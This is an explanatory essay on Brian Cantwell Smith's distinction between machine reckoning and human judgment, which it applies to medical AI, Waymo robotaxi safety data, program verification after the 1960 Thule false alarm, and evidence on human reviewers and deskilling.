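# Brian Cantwell Smith on deploying AI responsibly and keeping judgment with humans

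## Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith (1950–2025) was a philosopher and computer scientist who argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (MIT Press, 2019) that AI systems calculate extremely well but lack judgment. For his doctorate at MIT, he designed 3-Lisp, a programming language whose programs could examine their own operation. He was a principal scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) from 1981 to 1996, according to a Santa Fe Institute biography. He then taught at Indiana University and Duke before moving to Toronto. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, he served there as dean of the Faculty of Information and held the Reid Hoffman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and the Human from 2018 until he retired in August 2025. He died on September 6, 2025.

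Smith wanted people to use the distinction in his book's subtitle, between reckoning and judgment. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, a friend of his for thirty years, quotes the book at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026). In the book, Smith wrote that deciding which combinations of people and machines should do which tasks depends on knowing what intelligence is, what AI has accomplished and what capacities each kind of work requires. He was terrified that people would rely on machines in situations that need judgment, and that, too impressed by machine calculation, they would start to expect only calculation from each other.

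### Reckoning

Smith took the word "reckoning" from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2019 essay for Scientific American, Smith traced AI's original idea of intelligence to Hobbes's maxim "Reason ... is nothing but reckoning." Hobbes treated reasoning as a form of calculation, a model that Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, finds in his *De Corpore* of 1655. Smith uses Hobbes's word without accepting that reason is only reckoning.

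Lucy Keer quotes the book's definition of reckoning in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022). A system reckons when it manipulates representations, or behaves in other ways that people can interpret as meaningful, without understanding what the representations are about or being able to hold them to account against the world. A pocket calculator is one of the plainest examples. Its owner may read the digits as dollars or kilometers, but nothing in the calculator relates to either.

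Under this definition, calculation of any difficulty can count as reckoning. Mitchell, writing in February 2026, includes winning gold medals in mathematics competitions, writing complex computer code, predicting protein structure and conversing fluently. So on Smith's account, doing better than last year's machine at some task does not by itself bring a machine closer to judgment, because it may just be better at reckoning.

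First-wave AI, also called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI", John Haugeland's label), applied logical rules to explicit symbols. From "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", such a program derives that Socrates is mortal. Smith characterized this as deep inference, many steps long, over a small number of strongly correlated variables. Second-wave AI, meaning machine learning and above all deep neural networks that learn from large amounts of data, performs shallow inference over a huge number of weakly correlated variables. One pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph contains a cat, but, as Schrier explains, a network that has processed millions of photographs can combine the pixels into an answer. Despite these differences, Smith put both under reckoning because both manipulate representations that arrive as input, and because he thought neither understands what it is talking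 about.

Chatbots became widespread only after Smith's book was published, and his friends disagreed about whether they understand what they say. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and Toronto computer scientist, told the University of Toronto that they do, and in the same way people do. Güven Güzeldere, a consciousness researcher, sided with Smith at a memorial event, saying that large language models confirm his critique rather than escape it, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026). Better test scores alone can't settle the disagreement, because Smith's definition of judgment depends on how a system relates to the things its representations are about. To say what the right relation would be, Smith first had to explain how anyone comes to have things to think about.

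### Registration and the islands of Georgian Bay

Smith uses "registration" to mean finding the world intelligible as objects, properties and relations. A registration scheme is one way of doing so. His example was Georgian Bay in Ontario.

Paul Taylor, who discussed the book in the London Review of Books in 2021, describes the comparison between a map and an aerial photograph of the bay. The map gives every island a clean outline, so anyone can count them exactly. The photograph also shows the rock under the water. Each island slopes away into shoals, and it is hard to say where it stops and the lake begins, or exactly how many islands there are. A ledge that barely breaks the surface may or may not count as an island, and two outcroppings joined by a ridge a foot underwater could be one island or two.

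In a passage that Keer quotes, Smith wrote that islands are hard to count because the world holds far more detail than any set of clear and distinct ideas can capture. He thought it almost completely wrong to blame the vagueness of the word "island." The photograph shows more than the map does, because the mapmaker got clean outlines by leaving most of the detail out. In the Scientific American essay, Smith wrote that what people keep and what they leave out depends partly on their interests, culture, communities and projects. A kayaker and a land surveyor could count the same islands differently, and both could be right for their purposes.

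The designers of first-wave AI assumed that the world consists of discrete objects with unambiguous properties, and they entered descriptions of those objects by hand. Elliott Hauser, in a review titled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "registering human registrations" and gives the example of a program that might suggest putting an infected kidney in boiling water. Boiling would clear the infection but kill the patient, and the program had too little connection to the world to take that into account. Taylor gives a milder example from medical records. One standard terminology classifies arteries as soft tissue, which seems reasonable if soft tissue is anything that isn't bone. It follows that an aortic aneurysm is a disorder of soft tissue, a classification that is logical but still feels out of place.

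Second-wave AI starts from masses of low-level detail, and Smith thought this was why it succeeded where first-wave AI had struggled. He concluded more generally that dividing the world into objects is an achievement of intelligence, and that AI research can't take those objects for granted. In game playing, he wrote, second-wave systems are learning to register the world on their own. In other cases, people label the data first ("that is a stop sign") and the systems learn to mimic the labelers. Mitchell extends the point about labeling to language models, which learn from human writing, where people have already divided up the world.

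Registration alone does not separate people from machines. Smith called some of it an undeniable strength of second-wave systems. His complaint was about what happens when a registration is wrong.

### What judgment requires

Smith defined judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. This wording, from his abstract for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Brian Cantwell Smith* (2020), matches the book's. Mitchell explains that "dispassionate" here means fair, unbiased and open-minded, and that it goes together with caring about the world; Smith's own phrase was "dispassionate passion". The definition rests on a set of demands on how a thinker relates to the world.

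To begin with, thought must be directed at the world itself and not only at inputs. Leif Weatherby, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, compresses the contrast to a line: people depend on context, machines on input. The book has a good example, which Keer reproduces. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster pulls out your stick and pushes in another. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. That it gets the wrong stick is the lesser problem. The computer cannot distinguish the two cases at all, because it has only the description "what is in the drive" and whatever happens to satisfy it. You meant one particular stick, and you would go on meaning that one while it sat in the trickster's pocket. (A programmer could make the computer check serial numbers, but that swaps one description for a longer one, and a determined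 trickster can forge a serial number.)

Someone who means the thing itself can also discover that it isn't as it seemed. So judgment requires telling appearance from reality, and it requires deference. By deference, Smith means treating the world as the authority, so that a representation has to change when it doesn't match the world.

Smith also thought that judgment requires existential commitment, which means having something at stake in the world and caring whether one's picture of it is right. A system with judgment is vulnerable to real threats and cares about what it is thinking about. Haugeland, a philosopher and close friend who influenced Smith a good deal, called this caring "giving a damn". Schrier connects existential commitment to living bodies. An animal with a badly mistaken picture of its surroundings is in real trouble, while a program that mislabels a cat loses nothing,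 so perhaps AI lacks a body to suffer the consequences more than it lacks a brain. This is probably too quick a reading of Smith, because he required caring as well as vulnerability, and a laptop can be vulnerable to spilled coffee without caring about it.

Wilson (2019), in *The promise of artificial intelligence*, quotes Smith as saying that systems with full judgment would "go to bat for the truth", refuse falsehoods and balk at impossibilities, though Smith saw no such systems on the horizon. An engineer might reply that a program can reliably reject falsehoods without caring about anything, and ask why caring should matter if the answers are right. Smith's account seems easiest to resist here. His best reply is that a program rejects the kinds of falsehood its designers or its data prepared it for, and that no list of these is complete.

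Smith's last requirement is that a person with judgment hold registration schemes to account, as well as the particular beliefs framed in them. He denied that there is any total world model or universal conceptual scheme, so sometimes the concepts themselves are wrong. He illustrated this with childcare. A child left in charge allows a catastrophe and then protests, "But I did everything you said!" The child may well be telling the truth, because whoever gave the instructions didn't anticipate that danger. We entrust childcare to adults because we expect them to notice when the instructions no longer fit the situation.

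### The coffee cup

Smith illustrates most of these demands with one example in the Scientific American essay. He imagines a cup of coffee in front of him. His perceptual system produces the hypothesis that the cup has spontaneously leaped two inches into the air. He does not believe it, despite the evidence of his own eyes. Impossible things do not happen, so he takes the apparent impossibility as a sign that he has misunderstood something. To find the mistake, he asks whether he blinked without realizing it, someone jostled the desk, what he drank a moment ago wasn't coffee, or an earthquake is underway. He tries to repair the error, and he allows that the registration scheme itself could be at fault and might need replacing.

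Some of the candidate explanations, such as a blink or a doctored drink, would mean that the cup never moved. Others, such as a jostled desk or an earthquake, would mean that it moved, but not spontaneously. Smith is ready to give up either the perception or his first description of what he perceived, but not his commitment to a single world in which a cup rises only if something makes it rise.

A reckoning system could do part of this. A programmer could add a rule that cups never rise unaided, and the program would reject the reading. Smith anticipated this sort of move when he wrote that a world model or causal model is not enough, because any such model is "preregistered", meaning that someone has already settled which objects and relations it contains. The man at the desk balks because he expects everything he registers to fit into the same world as everything else, not because he has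 looked up a rule about cups. He would balk just as fast at a cup that was in two rooms at once, without ever having considered the case.

This is a persuasive description of good thinking, but it lacks detail as a specification. Keer, a sympathetic reader, could not tell when Smith was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving a placeholder for a future theory. The example doesn't explain how a brain does this, or give observers a test to tell a machine that holds its perceptions to account from one with a very long list of rules.

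### An ideal that people often miss

Almost anyone would doubt the leaping cup, but judgment in the full sense is rarer. Smith tied the word to its ordinary use, in which we say that someone lacks judgment when they haven't considered the consequences or have failed to uphold justice and humanity. He likened it to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom. In U of T Magazine's *The Limits of AI*, he answered a question about whether even experts have misconceptions about AI by citing achievements of human intelligence, such as judging a court case fairly and honestly and inspiring children to stand witness to what matters. Smith called judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, one that many cultures had forged over thousands of years, though people often fall short of it.

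This makes his comparison a little lopsided. He compared machines as he found them with humans "at their best". A tired clerk who stamps forms without reading them isn't exercising judgment either. The clerk still differs from the stamp, because we hold adults to the standard of exercising judgment and can reproach them for not meeting it, which would make no sense with a stamp. But when a task needs judgment, the person now doing it may not be exercising any.

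Smith's definition of judgment does not restrict it to humans. Schrier notes that Smith was sympathetic to materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments do not exclude genuinely intelligent AI. Mitchell quotes a sentence of his about any "understander—human, AI, whatever". But he predicted that neither deep learning nor any successor then proposed would lead to genuine intelligence, and he thought that nobody in AI had begun to wrestle with what constructing judgment would involve.

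## Deciding whether a task can be given to a machine

Smith's first fear was that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for genuine judgment. He did not fear machines as such, and in a passage Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he assumes that people will soon have to live "in productive communion" with synthetic intelligent creatures. Mitchell pairs the fear with a remark by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who was far more afraid of machine stupidity than of machine intelligence. On this view, the danger lies in how people assign work. A machine that reckons brilliantly will keep reckoning when the situation is no longer the kind its builders had in mind. Its output will look the same as before, so people may not notice the change.

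Smith wanted people to use these systems for the reckoning they do well. In the Scientific American essay, he gives the example of a second-wave system that, besides classifying an x-ray as lung cancer, could capture the tumor's density, contrast and shape, any of which might bear on the choice of drug or the likely outcome. The label "lung cancer" alone omits these details. According to Hauser's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith objected to the common practice of reducing a complex network to a single tag or credit score, because it repeats first-wave AI's mistake of forcing the world into neat categories. He would presumably have been happy for an oncologist to use the extra detail, but much less happy for a single label to trigger treatment automatically.

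### Answering for every step

Smith also wrote that unless a system is genuinely intelligent, people should use it only if they will take responsibility for everything that goes into its results, meaning "every registration scheme, every inferential step, and every 'piece of data'" (p. 80, quoted in a review of the book by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk). Responsibility falls to people because a machine without judgment can't answer for its own work.

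A hypothetical example, not Smith's own, illustrates what this would demand. A hospital buys a neural network to read chest x-rays. For each image, the network gives a probability that the patient has lung cancer, and the hospital calls the patient back if the probability is above a certain threshold.

The hospital would first have to take responsibility for the categories. Whoever labeled the training images decided what "cancer" meant. They may have relied on biopsies or on one radiologist's reading of each image, and in the second case the network has learned to predict a radiologist's opinion. Somebody also decided what to do about faint shadows that two radiologists would call differently, which are much like the half-submerged ledges in Georgian Bay. Taylor, whose field includes medical diagnosis, wrote in the London Review of Books that people can agree on the words for a patient's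 condition and still lack well-defined concepts for those words.

Checking the training data is more tedious. The images came from other hospitals, with other scanners and other patients, and some are probably mislabeled. A team with enough money and patience could audit a decent sample, but Smith wrote "every," so a sample would not meet his requirement.

The inferential steps make the condition impossible to meet literally. A doctor could at least read the rules of a first-wave program. A neural network with 25 million adjustable weights is small by current standards, but a reader who checked one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 289 days and would learn almost nothing, because a single weight rarely stands for anything a doctor would recognize. The supplier might offer software that explains each result in words, such as "irregular mass, upper left lobe." Hauser reports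 that Smith doubted this kind of explanation would help. The explanation has to use people's own coarse terms, which brings back the simplification that Smith blamed for the harm.

If taking responsibility means having checked and approved each step, no hospital can use a large neural network, which seems stricter than Smith wanted, given his hopes for x-rays. If it only means accepting blame and paying damages, the condition hardly rules anything out, since any hospital with good insurance can meet it. A reading between these two is probably the most workable. The hospital would test the network on its own patients, look for groups on whom it does badly, keep monitoring it after launch, and give a named doctor the authority to switch it off. Medicine already handles other things it doesn't fully understand this way. Surgeons used ether for generations without knowing how it worked, and nobody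 can audit the inferential steps in a radiologist's head, though the radiologist can personally answer for the result. On this reading, however, the hospital vouches for the network's track record rather than its reasoning, which is much less than Smith asked for.

### What the instructions leave out

A track record covers only the situations that have come up so far. Smith illustrates this gap with a child who followed every instruction and still let a catastrophe happen. Similarly, the list that parents leave for a babysitter might include the bedtime, the peanut allergy and the neighbor's phone number, but not what to do about a smell of gas. The parents could add gas, and then a stranger at the door who says he is an uncle, but the list would still be incomplete because what matters depends on circumstances that nobody has thought of yet. An adult babysitter can handle what the list leaves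 out because she knows what it is for. "Not everything that is important can be said," Smith wrote in the Scientific American essay, and he thought the same was true of any finite model of the world.

Learning from examples makes the list far longer, but it is still a list. Mitchell recalls a Sesame Street book that Deb Raji and colleagues used in a 2021 paper on AI benchmarks. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. When he thinks he has seen it all, he opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell thinks AI still can't deal reliably with what the list leaves out.

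This argument shows only that no set of instructions is complete, not how often the omissions matter or how much damage they do. For some tasks, a rule like "stop and call someone" might handle most of the situations the instructions leave out. This is an empirical question, and there is now a lot of data on city driving.

### Driverless taxis

According to Taylor in the London Review of Books in 2021, Smith argued that safely controlling a self-driving car in a city would require judgment. But Taylor thought it at least possible that careful engineering could produce a car that was safe enough, "even if it doesn't really know what it is doing."

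Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 1,023 such crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 841 fewer, the figure Waymo announced in September 2026. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

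Waymo is evaluating its own safety here, so the method matters. The human rate comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's researchers weight it toward the areas where the taxis drive most, and raise it because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower. Waymo's rate of crashes that set off an airbag, for which the researchers make no such correction, is also 82 percent lower.

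The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed the crash reports that self-driving car companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than the human rate. In Austin, its overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody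 can calculate the same rates for them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that neither comparison includes freeways, where people have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's five areas get little or no snow, and 271 million miles is still too few for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Robotaxis also drive part of the time with nobody inside, which makes their injury rate look better. But airbags go off in empty cars too, and the airbag figure is just as good.

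For Smith's purposes, the most important limitation of the crash comparison is that its human drivers include the drunk, the sleepy and people looking at their phones. Waymo's biggest advantage is in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, plausibly in large part because they never look away. Waymo has compared its software's collision avoidance with that of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Smith was describing people at their best, and the crash rates don't show whether a Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

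They are still strong evidence for Taylor's side. Smith was wrong if he meant that a car without judgment couldn't drive city streets as safely as people do now.

### Has the task changed?

One could reply on Smith's behalf that Waymo's cars aren't doing the task he had in mind. A licensed driver can go anywhere, including in snow or on a freeway, without anyone to ask for help. Waymo's cars drive unsupervised only in areas and conditions the company has approved, and their software can request help from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, so the agents can't be doing the driving. Waymo says they answer specific requests for information, and the software can reject their answers. But when the staff of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies in 2026 how often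 their software requests help, all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. So outsiders can't tell how much human judgment went into those 271 million miles.

Remote help doesn't always improve a machine's decisions. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software asked a remote agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them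 before the Waymo did.

Other failures fit Smith's account better. Waymo finished sending out a software fix for the school bus problem in November 2025. A year later the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). California barred Waymo from its freeways the same month. The state said that three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Within days Waymo issued recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars.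 Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem. Even so, a police officer who holds up a hand at a green light is suspending the usual rules, and Smith thought we need adults to notice when those rules no longer apply.

City driving seems to contain moments that call for something like judgment. They are apparently rare enough, or harmless enough, that a car can handle some of them badly and still injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Smith's defender is right that Waymo achieved this partly by narrowing the task, and that people used judgment in deciding where the cars may go and when the software should ask for help. But this reply is easy to overuse. If every task a machine masters is then reclassified as a reckoning task, no one can use Smith's warning to decide in advance what not to hand over.

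### Comparing errors instead

Pamuk similarly complains that Smith's book gives no way to tell the two kinds of task apart. She says that people's reasoning in many jobs is already closer to reckoning, and that other tasks may start to look that way only after a machine does them well. Something similar happened to mental arithmetic, which people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries took as a sign of genius in a mathematician or astronomer, but which was dismissed as mindless once machines could do it. A New York lawyer who commented on Mitchell's essay called Smith's distinction perhaps the most useful framework they had come across for high-stakes professional work, but also complained that law firms have no map to show them when they have crossed the line.

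Pamuk also argues that judgment may be the wrong criterion. People have the capacity for it, but Smith admits that they often fall short. To choose between a person and a machine, we would need to know how often each gets a given kind of decision wrong and how bad the consequences are. Pamuk accepts that the answer might sometimes be to remove the person, even from a decision that appears to need judgment, since AI doesn't, for now, seem to be willfully cruel or self-interested. The taxi figures are one such comparison, and they favor the machine.

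This seems basically right for taxis. Pamuk concedes that weighing errors might itself be a symptom of the calculating habit of mind that Smith feared. A more practical difficulty is that the method needs errors that people can count. Everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad, and hospitals and police keep records of such injuries. When a judge decides which parent a child should live with, no later record will prove the decision wrong, and the parents may never agree about it. Averages also hide how errors cluster. Human drivers make different mistakes on different days, whereas thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, and can keep making it after the company thinks it has fixed the problem. So comparing errors works best where people agree on what a bad outcome is and there are enough cases for rare disasters to show up.

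Pamuk adds that a utilitarian might reject Smith's division altogether. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, so for them acting well means solving a maximization problem, which takes data and computing power but no particular commitment to the world. People may even be worse at this than machines, because living in the world gives them biases. Pamuk thinks some followers of the philosopher John Rawls might also be won over if an algorithm proved better at applying his principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off.

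Smith has a decent answer to the utilitarian. Before a machine can maximize well-being, someone has to decide whose well-being counts, what it consists of and which measurements will stand for it. This is what Smith calls registration, and it can go wrong in all the ways he described. But a utilitarian could accept this, leave those decisions to people, and give the rest to a machine without minding that it cares about nobody.

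### Political and technical decisions

Pamuk offers her own test, which is that political decisions require judgment, while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. She infers it from *The Political Philosophy of AI* by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, which she reviews alongside Smith's book, though Coeckelbergh doesn't state the rule himself. He draws on Hannah Arendt and a longer tradition in which people acquire judgment by dealing with fellow citizens and imagining how things look from other people's positions.

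The rule works for some cases. Deciding whether to allow driverless taxis near a city's schools is political, while identifying the object ahead as a bus is technical. The rule works badly for babysitting, which hardly anyone would call political but which is close to Smith's own example of why we need judgment. It is also hard to apply to a doctor deciding how much to tell a frightened patient. Another problem is that the rule could put most decisions in the same category. Coeckelbergh holds that the issues AI raises are almost always political, and Pamuk notes that if he is right, most decisions involving AI will need judgment.

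It is more useful for dividing up a single task. Suppose the hospital with the x-ray network screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have lung cancer. At one threshold, the network misses 5 cancers and the hospital calls back 900 healthy people. At a higher threshold, it misses 15 and the hospital calls back 300. A spreadsheet can calculate both sets of numbers, but whether it is worth missing ten more cancers to spare 600 people a frightening phone call is a question about what people owe each other. It looks technical mainly because the hospital encounters it as a software setting. If the supplier picked the default and nobody at the hospital looked at it, the hospital is already responsible for that decision without knowing that anyone made it.

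## Keeping people involved and raising the standard of human judgment

On October 5, 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, because the system was new, international tension wasn't especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They were right. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers hadn't anticipated. Smith told this story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper he prepared for a physicians' congress in Budapest on preventing nuclear war.

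The US Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which uses mathematics to prove that programs are correct. Smith thought such a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, for a reason that applies to all software.

### What a proof leaves out

Before designers build a computer system, they have to choose a model of the situation, which includes the features they think matter and ignores the rest. The designers of some traffic lights modeled traffic as metal passing over a detector in the road, and cyclists have trouble at those lights because bicycles don't contain enough iron. From the model, designers write a specification of what the system should do and a program that sets out how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will meet the specification.

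Smith gave the example of a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves it correct, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. With 1 ruled out, the program can still return −1 and −14. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what such a proof establishes "relative consistency" instead of "correctness," since it shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

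The author of that program can find the mistake by running it. The moonrise error was worse because it lay in the model, and a proof doesn't compare the model with the world. Designers who hadn't thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification too, and the program could still have met that specification. A simulation wouldn't have helped, because its designers would have built it from the same model.

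Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, disputed parts of this in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He argued that when a program only does arithmetic, its subject matter is mathematics, so there is no gap between model and world, provided the chip works. He also said he would sleep more easily if all the weapons software had proofs. But he agreed that a proof doesn't generally guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and like Smith, he saw the requirements as the potential weak point. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements," in a column that the blogger egdaylight connects with Smith's paper.

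Smith also doubted that verification would work for large systems. In 1985 it could handle programs of up to several hundred lines. His doubt now looks wrong. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

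The proofs show that certain test programs won't crash on inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A processor is much easier to model than the sky over Greenland, so these proofs are probably worth a lot. But the main argument still holds, because a warning system built entirely from software that never crashes could still mistake the moon for missiles.

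### The trouble with operators

Smith saw a dilemma in letting people intervene in a system, because they can repair its mistakes, as they did at Thule in 1960, but can also add their own. The Three Mile Island nuclear plant gave its operators plenty of room to intervene, and they failed to act "appropriately" (the quotation marks are Smith's). In another American false alarm, an operator loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that happened to take over when the main machine had a problem. For some tense moments, people mistook the simulation for a real attack. Designers who shut people out can better predict how the system will behave, but they lose the common sense that people used at Thule.

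Ladkin thought designers could handle this with a conditional specification, which states how the system will behave if the operators do their part. He conceded that making sure they do is harder. Smith had already objected that this kind of specification pushes designers toward describing what happens inside the machine, such as raising a voltage, rather than what everyone wants, which is for the machine to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

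People, like machines, think with partial models, so Smith didn't argue for human decisions on the grounds that people get things right. He wrote that we should be uneasy about either a machine or a person having only a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe. One strategy he suggested was to negotiate treaties that slow the weapons down. That would give people time to think, as the people who assessed the Thule alarm did when they remembered where Khrushchev was.

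Smith argued that we ask people to be reliable and responsible. A soldier who murders civilians can face a court-martial even if he was following strict orders. Smith didn't think engineers could simply build this responsibility into computers. He wrote that AI in 1985 was about as far from it "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon." He added that even a responsible computer would sometimes do the wrong thing, as responsible people do, because it would have to think with models that leave things out.

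### People in the loop, or algorithms

According to Hauser's review of his book, Smith wanted people always to bring human judgment into the use of reckoning systems. He commended research on keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews or makes the decision that an automated system informs, and research on putting algorithms in the loop to assist human judgment. In the hospital with the x-ray network, the network could list the patients to call back and a doctor could approve the list. Or the doctor could read the x-rays and use the network's measurements to catch what she had missed.

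Smith's reason for wanting the doctor involved appears in the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, which distinguishes ethical deliberation from ethical consequence (Smith, 2017). The callback list has ethical consequences however the hospital produces it, but deliberating about them takes judgment. He thought that, given current understanding, people were likely to build only systems that reckon.

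### What an explanation throws away

The doctor who approves the list needs some basis for rejecting it. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide that basis through software that gives reasons for a network's output.

Smith objected that such reasons have to use people's own coarse terms, which can lose a lot of detail. A network layer that holds 1,000 numbers could be in 2<sup>1000</sup> different states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, even if each number could only be on or off. Explaining the result with one of 20 standard findings, such as "irregular mass," sorts all of those states into 20 bins, which Hauser calls "conceptual collapse."

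This is a good objection to treating the explanation as a full account of what the network did, but a weaker one to using it as a warning. If the network were relying on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the x-ray, the words "hospital stamp" would be enough to warn the doctor. Doctors also explain themselves in coarse categories, though a colleague can question them further.

Explanations have other problems in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, José Daniel Sánchez notes that the common methods for explaining predictions produce approximations after the fact, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may make doctors trust the system more without making them any better at spotting its errors.

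Nobody knows whether people could understand everything a network represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that affect a network's computation but that people fundamentally can't comprehend. The claim that there are none is still a conjecture. Even if it is true, people might have to learn new concepts instead of describing the network with the ones they already have. Smith would presumably have approved, since this would amount to a new registration scheme, but it is a lot to ask of a doctor with many x-rays to read.

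### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The evidence from medicine is not very encouraging. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Real products are wrong far less often, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

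Another trial in the same review fits Smith's view less well. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, had a median score of 76 percent, and doctors without it 74 percent. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent. Taken at face value, this supports Pamuk's suggestion that people might sometimes do better to take the human out of the loop. Smith could fairly reply that whoever wrote the cases had already done much of the registering by choosing which facts about the patient to include, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find those facts.

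Algorithms that assist people have a better record. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers without AI, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added.

The people who dismissed the Thule alarm had information that the radar system lacked. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the same image the supposed AI had assessed, and the Waymo agent who wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus was over a thousand miles away. This suggests that reviewers are most useful when they have their own information and enough time to use it, and that those who only look at the same screen again may mostly be there to take the blame.

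### Losing skill

Reviewers may also get worse at a task because they usually have a machine to help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four Polish centers had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers examined colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). Each of these experienced doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers said in comments quoted by The Hospitalist.

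The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and they were right to be cautious. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the drop in detection may just reflect busier doctors. The drop was also larger at centers that started with higher detection rates, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high partly by luck.

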